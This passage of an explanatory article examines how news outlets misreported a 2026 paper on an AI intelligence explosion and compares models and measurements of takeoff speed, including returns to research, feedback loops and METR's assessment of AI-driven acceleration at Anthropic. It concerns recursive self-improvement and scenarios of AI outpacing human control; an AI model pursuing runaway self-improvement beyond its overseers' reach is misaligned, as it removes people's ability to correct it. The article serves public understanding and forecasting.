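The most common weakness, found in the Axios report, is leaving out the acceleration that comes first. "A year's worth of advances could occur in a matter of weeks" correctly describes a tenfold pace, but a reader who doesn't know about the preceding 17 months could easily imagine an ordinary month, then an explosion, then a transformed world a few weeks later. Adding a phrase such as "after about a year and a half of accelerating progress" would prevent this.

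Calling the five weeks an extreme case is a more forgivable mistake. The figure comes from averaging central estimates, and a higher r would give a shorter time. But it assumes there are no other obstacles, so 梦瑶's label is partly right.

In an otherwise careful account, DeepTech深科技 took the central estimates as a sign that diminishing returns were not yet strong enough to hold progress back. It didn't mention in that passage that two of the intervals allow for the opposite. Chan and colleagues put the intervals in an endnote, where a busy reporter would be unlikely to look.

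At least one report made the acceleration sound milder than the original did. *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협"* (정, 2026), on the Korean site iNews24, defined an intelligence explosion as years of progress shortened to months and left out "or less". But it also overstated the certainty, omitting the frictions and saying in its first paragraph that the explosion would follow if present trends continue, with human extinction as the worst case.

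The researchers' publicity was no more careful than the press. GovAI, the research organisation where Chan works, published a summary page under the same title. *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?* gives "months or less" and calls the evidence preliminary, but the only frictions it names are diminishing returns and hard-to-automate tasks, which it says the feedback loop could overcome. The Axios story gave readers a better idea of what could go wrong with the forecast.

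### The closing window

The most widely repeated line came from the end of the paper, where Chan and colleagues wrote that once an intelligence explosion begins, "the window for action may close". They meant that governments should prepare beforehand, since building legal and physical safeguards can take years. The sentence gives no date or number of weeks, and it applies only once an explosion has begun.

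Axios used the phrase in a version of its headline for search engines and social media, but with a different condition, "if AI begins improving itself". AI is already improving itself in the broad sense of recursive self-improvement that Evan Hubinger used. A reader who combined the two would conclude that the window was closing in September 2026. Olson's article also described recursive self-improvement as AI systems improving themselves "rapidly", although the definition in the Axios explainer it linked to, published six days earlier, did not include speed.

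On the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, 董's *“AI教父”Hinton首篇RSI论文* went further by putting the five weeks in its full headline next to the statement that humanity's window "may already be short". This turned a warning about what happens after the explosion starts into one about how little time is left now. According to the summary under the headline, a year's progress would take only five weeks once AI research was fully automated. Like the headline, the summary left out the run-up. The body of the article included the missing parts, among them steady returns to research and a tenfold rise over about a year and a half.

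These headlines mostly lead to the date misreading. "On the eve", "closer than imagined" (DeepTech深科技's headline) and "may already be short" are all claims about when an explosion will start, not how fast it will be. Hinton had encouraged this kind of summary. According to 董, he posted on 3 October that the idea of an explosion was old but that many leading researchers had only recently come to believe it could happen soon. That is fair to report, but it is a separate claim from the five weeks.

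### How "overnight" gets in

A news story can suggest an overnight event without using the word "overnight". IT之家's *20余名行业领袖示警“智能爆炸”，Anthropic、OpenAI高管呼吁关注AI自我改进* (2026), a short Chinese summary of a Bloomberg story, described the danger as a "sudden acceleration" of AI and gave no figure for how long it might last. It also said the researchers wanted emergency plans for different "fast takeoff" scenarios, although the paper's phrase was "scenarios involving extreme AI progress".

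The substitution, which IT之家 may have taken from Bloomberg, can mislead readers because "fast takeoff" already had older definitions. A Chinese reader who looked the term up in Bostrom would learn that it means minutes, hours or days, and would reasonably but wrongly conclude that Hinton and Bengio had warned of superintelligence within a week.

The clearest case in opinion writing is Noah Smith's remark, in late November 2026, that almost every AI safety discussion he came across was about the near-instant explosion in Vinge's stories. This is hard to reconcile with the most prominent AI safety paper of that autumn, published two months earlier, which included a 17-month run-up. Smith may have been thinking of conversations, where people talk loosely.

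The distinction matters because many objections, such as George Hotz's complaint about the wait for chips and shipping, work only against the overnight version. Seventeen months is long enough for about two dozen consecutive three-week voyages from China, and the feedback loop that Chan and colleagues describe doesn't depend on shipments, because it runs on computers that companies already own. A critic of their argument would do better to challenge r or cite the shortage of computing power for experiments.

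### When "overnight" is accurate

The overnight reading is defensible because it is the oldest meaning of the term. Vinge and Bostrom measured a hard or fast takeoff in days or less, and Yudkowsky at first said weeks or hours. A journalist who describes such scenarios as nearly overnight, as Gizmodo did with Vinge's in 2008, is reporting them correctly.

The words "or less" after "years into months" also set no lower limit, so an explosion that packed years of progress into a weekend would satisfy Chan and colleagues' definition.

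If their equation kept holding after the first nine doublings, the next 13 would take about seven weeks in total, and by the end of them AI would be making more than a year's progress every day. The curve would go vertical in the following two days. Anyone who thinks the equation holds that far has good reason to expect something very like an overnight event, with a year and a half of warning.

Chan and colleagues reject that extrapolation. They write that such equations break down in the limit, because people or machines have to solve some problems in sequence and hardware speed is limited. They add that r must eventually fall below 1 as AI approaches physical limits. Software would have to become about 500 times better to reach the five-week pace and about four million times better to reach a year's progress in a day, with r staying above 1 throughout. The historical data behind the estimate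 don't show that this much improvement is available.

People also say "overnight" when they only mean "too fast to react to". A legislature that needs several years to pass a law and set up a regulator would find 17 months very sudden. That use is fine in conversation, but in a news report it will mislead some readers. Reporters could instead write "faster than governments can respond", which is close to what Chan and colleagues feared.

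Whether the overnight reading is an error therefore depends mostly on whose view the writer is describing. It is accurate to say that Vinge imagined a takeoff within days. It would be false to say that Hinton and Bengio warn of superintelligence within days, although their definition doesn't rule it out. It is also wrong to say that AI researchers in general believe in an overnight takeoff, since some do but many prominent ones expect a slower one. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* applies the same term to a century of progress in a decade. Three weeks after putting his name to the September paper, Clark wrote that "we're in the early stages of the singularity", which would make no sense if he expected it to happen overnight.

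## How long a takeoff would last, according to models and measurements

In an intelligence explosion, each doubling of AI capability takes less time than the one before. Suppose the first doubling takes six months and each later one takes 30% less time than the previous one. The second then takes 4.2 months, the third 2.9 months and the tenth about a week. All ten take about 19 months and make AI 1,024 times as capable. The same ten doublings would take five years if each took six months, and about eight years if each took 10% longer than the one before.

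In the accelerating case, the first three doublings take 13 of the 19 months, so people living through it might notice little until late. The growth curve has a vertical asymptote, a mathematical singularity, so any number of further doublings after the tenth would fit into another 17 days.

A takeoff lasts at least as long as its first doubling, so if that doubling takes six months, no later acceleration can make the whole takeoff happen overnight. The September paper that Hinton and Bengio signed assumed a first doubling of about 4.5 months. If full automation suddenly made research 100 times faster, that doubling would take about 33 hours. Someone who expects an overnight takeoff therefore can't rely on a strong feedback loop alone. They also have to assume a huge jump at the beginning, or count from a later point, when AI is already improving very fast.

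### What the doublings measure

Intelligence has no natural unit, so researchers often measure "effective compute", which combines the amount of computing power with how efficiently AI developers use it. *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026), multiplies three yearly trends: chips give 1.5 times as much computing power per dollar, developers spend 2.5 times as much on them, and algorithms need a third as much computing power for the same result. Together, these multiply effective compute by 11.25 each year, which the report rounds down to ten.

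Tenfold growth a year means a doubling every 3.6 months. This is very fast, but it isn't an explosion in the mathematical sense, because the doubling time stays the same.

According to a footnote in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*, from the research group Forethought, a thousandfold increase in effective compute has recently been enough for one "GPT" of progress, roughly the step from one numbered GPT model to the next. That increase is about ten doublings, which take three years at DeepMind's rate and 19 months in the accelerating example.

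A thousand times the effective compute doesn't make an AI a thousand times smarter, though. Genewein and colleagues leave open whether steady exponential growth in effective compute will produce exponential growth in ability, linear growth, or something in between.

A blog post from Princeton CITP, a technology policy centre, uses chess to show how a machine could keep improving itself indefinitely without causing an intelligence explosion. If designing better machines has diminishing returns like those in chess, the rate of improvement might grow only with the logarithm of intelligence. Intelligence would then grow like T log T, where T is time, which is barely faster than a straight line. Each doubling would take nearly twice as long as the last. The post concludes that I. J. Good was wrong to say self-improvement would "unquestionably" lead to an explosion, though nobody knows whether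 AI research resembles chess in this way.

### Returns to research effort

Whether doublings get shorter or longer depends on the returns to research effort, labeled r in the September paper. This is the number of times software quality doubles when the total research effort put into the software doubles.

Suppose r is 2, AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed. Doubling the total research effort makes the software four times as good, so the same chips do research four times as fast. The next doubling requires twice as much work as the previous one, but at four times the speed it takes half as long. If r is 1, the work and the speed both double, so the next doubling takes the same time. If r is 0.5, the work doubles but the speed rises by only 41%, so the next doubling takes 41% longer. Progress therefore speeds itself up only if r is greater than 1.

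In this model, each doubling of software quality takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before. The 30% reduction in the opening example corresponds to an r of about 2.06, and the 10% increase to about 0.88. With a first doubling of six months, the results are:

| r | Each doubling compared with the last | Ten doublings | Twenty doublings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.88 | 10% longer | 8 years | 29 years |
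| 1 | The same | 5 years | 10 years |
| 1.2 | 11% shorter | 3.1 years | 4.1 years |
| 1.9 | 28% shorter | 21 months | 21 months |
| 2.06 | 30% shorter | 19 months | 20 months |

The September paper used central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9, at which ten doublings would take between 21 months and about three years. If r were 0.73, the low end of one of the paper's intervals, they would take about 20 years. Current estimates of r are too uncertain to rule out either a takeoff of under two years or one that lasts decades.

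The last column shows how much the threshold matters over more doublings. The second ten doublings take between a few weeks and a year above the threshold, but another two decades just below it. People who agree about the next two years of AI progress could therefore still disagree enormously about how long it would take to reach superintelligence.

### Forethought's three loops

The table assumes a fixed supply of chips, so it covers only the software loop, in which AI improves algorithms, data and training methods. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* also describes a loop in which AI designs better chips and another in which it helps produce more of them. The software loop alone would give a software intelligence explosion, adding chip design would give an "AI-technology" explosion, and all three loops would give a "full-stack" one.

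The roughly even odds of accelerating progress in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, also from Forethought, were for the software loop alone.

The main objection to a software explosion is that AI research needs computing power as well as researchers. Suppose half of a project's time goes to thinking and writing code, and the other half to experiments that have to wait for scarce chips. An AI that did the first half instantly would only double the project's speed. Copying it a million times would not help, because the copies would wait for the same chips.

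The best answer is that better algorithms also reduce the computing power that experiments need. If the computing power needed for a given result falls by two thirds each year, the same chips can run three times as many experiments of that kind a year later. But this doesn't help if useful experiments have to be as large as the biggest training runs, and the September paper could not settle whether they do. If they do, the other two loops would have to supply more computing power, and a takeoff would probably last years because factories take years to build.

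Ord shows that the growth curve can't become vertical unless the generation time, the time from a better AI to the next improvement it makes possible, rapidly approaches zero. He thinks other models have neglected this second constraint.

Suppose every doubling in the opening example requires a new training run of at least three months. The first two doublings still take six and 4.2 months, but each later one takes three. The first ten then take almost three years instead of 19 months, and the next ten take another two and a half years instead of about two weeks. The delay would be shorter if one run could produce several doublings.

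Tom Davidson's model, which predates Forethought's papers, covers an earlier part of the process. According to a summary on the LessWrong page for *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, his median estimate for going from 20% to 100% automation of cognitive tasks is 2.9 years, with an 80% interval of 0.8 to 12.5 years. Most of that period would come before the September paper's 17 months, which start when AI does all AI research. Together, the two estimates imply a takeoff of four or five years if it began at 20% automation, and a year or two if it began at full automation.

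### What METR found at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most direct evidence so far on whether AI is already speeding up AI development. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they interviewed about 15 employees and reviewed internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

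The main measure was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, but it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

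Including models from all developers brought the estimate down to 1.4. METR's two explanations were that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models.

METR guessed that AI caused most of the acceleration, perhaps 80%. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make very important contributions on its own to the central parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic reported "signs of life".

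Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. It said the redactions were meant to keep other AI developers from getting information that could speed them up. The missing material includes measures of algorithmic progress and details about bottlenecks, a serious gap for anyone trying to estimate how long a takeoff would last. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottlenecks that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders can't check the reasoning.

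Redaction made one of Anthropic's statements look more certain than it was. In the public version of an August report, the company said that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just under 2, but Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version.

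Anthropic uses the factor of two in its safety policy. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company's threshold for "dramatic acceleration" is met when overall progress is twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation is plausibly the reason. Cotra, who now works at METR but was not involved in its review of Anthropic's risk report, thought Anthropic had already crossed this threshold. That review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed an early warning threshold.

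### A bend or a jump

A rise in benchmark scores can come from one unusually good model rather than a lasting change in pace. LessWrong user dprkay (2026, *dprkay's Shortform*) redrew METR's graph with a single jump when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models. This fitted quite well, but the line after the jump still had to be 1.63 times as steep as the line before it, so the jump explains only part of the change.

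Mowshowitz (2026) also argues, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models make it hard to believe that Mythos was a one-off step and that the pace was otherwise unchanged. Someone looking only at public models could still argue this.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found an earlier acceleration across the industry. Progress had sped up on three of its four measures, and the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for ordinary models and one for "reasoning" models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The reasoning models jumped ahead and then improved two to three times as fast, but at a steady rate. A better method can speed up progress for years without setting off a process that keeps getting faster.

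Staff productivity is even weaker evidence of an explosion. In a July note, METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) used Anthropic's eightfold increase in merged code to estimate how much coding agents had helped its researchers. Under standard economic assumptions, he found that the agents had more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though others at METR disagreed. His estimate is far below eightfold because coding is only one part of research.

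METR's figure is therefore consistent with very different futures. If Anthropic now makes as much progress in one year as it used to make in two, that doesn't determine how long the next ten years' worth of progress, measured at the old rate, will take.

| What happens to the pace | Time for ten years of progress |
| --- | --- |
| It stays at twice the old rate | 5 years |
| It doubles every year | About 26 months |
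| It doubles after every two years' worth of progress | About 17 months |

The curve becomes vertical only in the third case, a little over two weeks after those ten years of progress are complete. All three cases start from the same measurement. To tell them apart, METR would need to repeat its assessment several times and find out whether the pace was still rising, and why.

Cotra's subtitle raises the most explosive possibility, that superintelligence could arrive within a year if the acceleration compounds. She calls this a "naive extrapolation". The year runs from November 2026, so the forecast is about when superintelligence would arrive, not how long the takeoff would last. If full automation came in mid-2027 and superintelligence that autumn, the takeoff would last only a few months by the definition used here.

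### Naam's loop

In his September guest post, Naam calculated that the self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself, "let alone run away". He expected progress to be very rapid compared with almost any other technology, but he did not expect a sudden explosion.

His claim can be pictured as a chain reaction. In a loop that is five times too weak, an improvement worth 100 points leads to another worth 20, then one worth four, and so on, for a total of 125. In a loop that is ten times too weak, the total is about 111. The extra improvements soon die out, so progress needs new input of people, chips or money each time.

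In Smith's summary, Naam argued that OpenAI's data showed AI automating only short pieces of the research process, and that each gain in AI ability should bring a smaller increase in the speed of research. Naam added that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more money and computing power, so better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing. He also saw no sign that AI progress was accelerating.

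Later evidence counts against the last point. METR published its assessment less than six weeks later, and even the estimate that includes other developers' models shows a 40% increase in pace. METR followed it with tests of public models on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the skills AI needs for AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. Naam had warned that forecasters keep underestimating AI and that he might do the same.

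His calculation about the strength of the loop may still be right. If AI is responsible for 80% of a 90% increase, it adds about 70% to the old pace, well above the 11% to 25% in the chain-reaction example. But the figures aren't quite comparable, because METR's measures how much AI helps now, and whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how much more the next AI will help. If the next generation raised the boost only from 70% to 80%, progress would settle at a fast but steady pace.

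Economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas make a sceptical argument that is compatible with METR's findings. Smith reports that they accept that AI progress has accelerated, but argue that each unit of progress costs more than the last. Their model suggests that ideas in AI research are getting harder to find. If so, a company can speed up its progress for years by spending more, then slow down when investors stop paying. METR is confident that training compute did not cause the acceleration, which is partial evidence against this explanation, though Anthropic could have spent more on staff, experiments and AI agents instead.

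In the essay that Smith quotes, Patel argues that AI systems already work about ten times as fast as people, so algorithmic progress should become radically faster once these systems match the best researchers. But working ten times as fast doesn't make a training run or an experiment finish ten times sooner.

The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan, a co-author of *AI as Normal Technology*, objects to measuring progress by automation. Anthropic credited Claude with 26% of research and development, up from 1% five months earlier, according to a summary by Chan and colleagues. Narayanan thinks such a rise is little evidence of an explosion, because handing tasks to AI, automating a whole process and making faster progress are different things. He notes that many software companies now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they ship products only moderately faster and still need people.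 He expects humans to remain a bottleneck in the work between tasks, which is essential but hard to specify.

METR's assessment partly addresses his criticism, since it measured how quickly models improved rather than how much work AI did. But the benchmarks cover well-specified tasks, so Salvaggio's objection about answers a computer can check applies to them too. If an AI improved quickly on such tasks and slowly on everything else, the benchmarks would suggest a faster takeoff than the one that occurred.

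### DeepMind's series of changes

Genewein and colleagues question the idea that AGI will arrive and transform society in one step. They write that if AI progress keeps accelerating, a better picture might be a series of transformative changes, as AI leads to breakthroughs in one field after another. They don't calculate the odds of either outcome.

A series of changes need not be slow, since the changes could come weeks or years apart. The paper explicitly leaves open whether society faces explosive change over months or slow shifts over decades, so a newspaper would be wrong to report that Google DeepMind expects a slow takeoff.

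They describe four routes from AGI to superintelligence, which could operate at the same time. Developers could scale up existing methods, find a new kind of AI, or combine many AI agents into a collective, and AI could improve itself. Self-improvement is the route most closely tied to an intelligence explosion. They define superintelligence as a system more capable than large organizations of people, which is a higher bar than "smarter than any person".

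Genewein and colleagues trace the idea that self-improving AI could grow hyperbolically, towards a vertical asymptote, to the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff in 1985. They expect frictions to slow any such growth into an S-curve well before it goes vertical, but nobody knows when the slowdown would come. The takeoff would stall if growth slowed before superintelligence, but a slowdown long afterwards would matter little to people living through the steep part of the curve.

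Falling costs could bring large changes even without breakthroughs. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI task falls by at least three quarters each year. At that rate, a job that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, $15,000 in eight and just under $1,000 in ten. Almost anyone could then use AI that only a few companies can now afford to run on the hardest problems. The researchers call this "Cognitive Industrialization", and it would take about a decade even without an intelligence explosion.

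In his introduction to Naam's post, Smith similarly said he expected the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" whether or not there was an intelligence explosion in 2027.

### Durations and the phrases that fit them

These sources count from different starting points, and several give no duration at all.

| Source | What it covers | Duration | A phrase that fits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Davidson's earlier model | From 20% to 100% of cognitive tasks | 0.8 to 12.5 years, median 2.9 | "Over a few years" |
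| September 2026 paper | From automated AI research to a tenfold pace | About 17 months, if r stays high enough | "Accelerating for a year or two" |
| *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* | A century of technological progress | Under ten years | "A century in a decade" |
| METR | Change of pace at one company | None | "About twice as fast on well-specified tasks" |
| Cotra | From November 2026 to superintelligence | Under a year, if acceleration compounds | "Possible within a year" |
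| Naam | Strength of the feedback loop | No runaway to time | "Fast progress without an explosion" |
| Genewein and colleagues | From AGI to superintelligence | Left open | "A series of changes" |

None of the estimates fits a takeoff "overnight". "Within months" fits the low end of Davidson's interval, the more extreme extrapolations from METR's data, and *AI 2027*, in which superintelligence follows automated programming in less than a year. "Within a few years" has the widest support and also fits Hanson's 2008 estimate that the change to a new growth mode would take a few years at most.

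METR's finding is the easiest to turn into a claim about takeoff. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI "twice as quickly as last year". METR's estimate was close to this, but it included the word "likely", applied only to well-specified tasks, and used a comparison period that began in March 2024. Calling this result "the start of an intelligence explosion" would require evidence that the pace will keep rising, which a single measurement can't provide.
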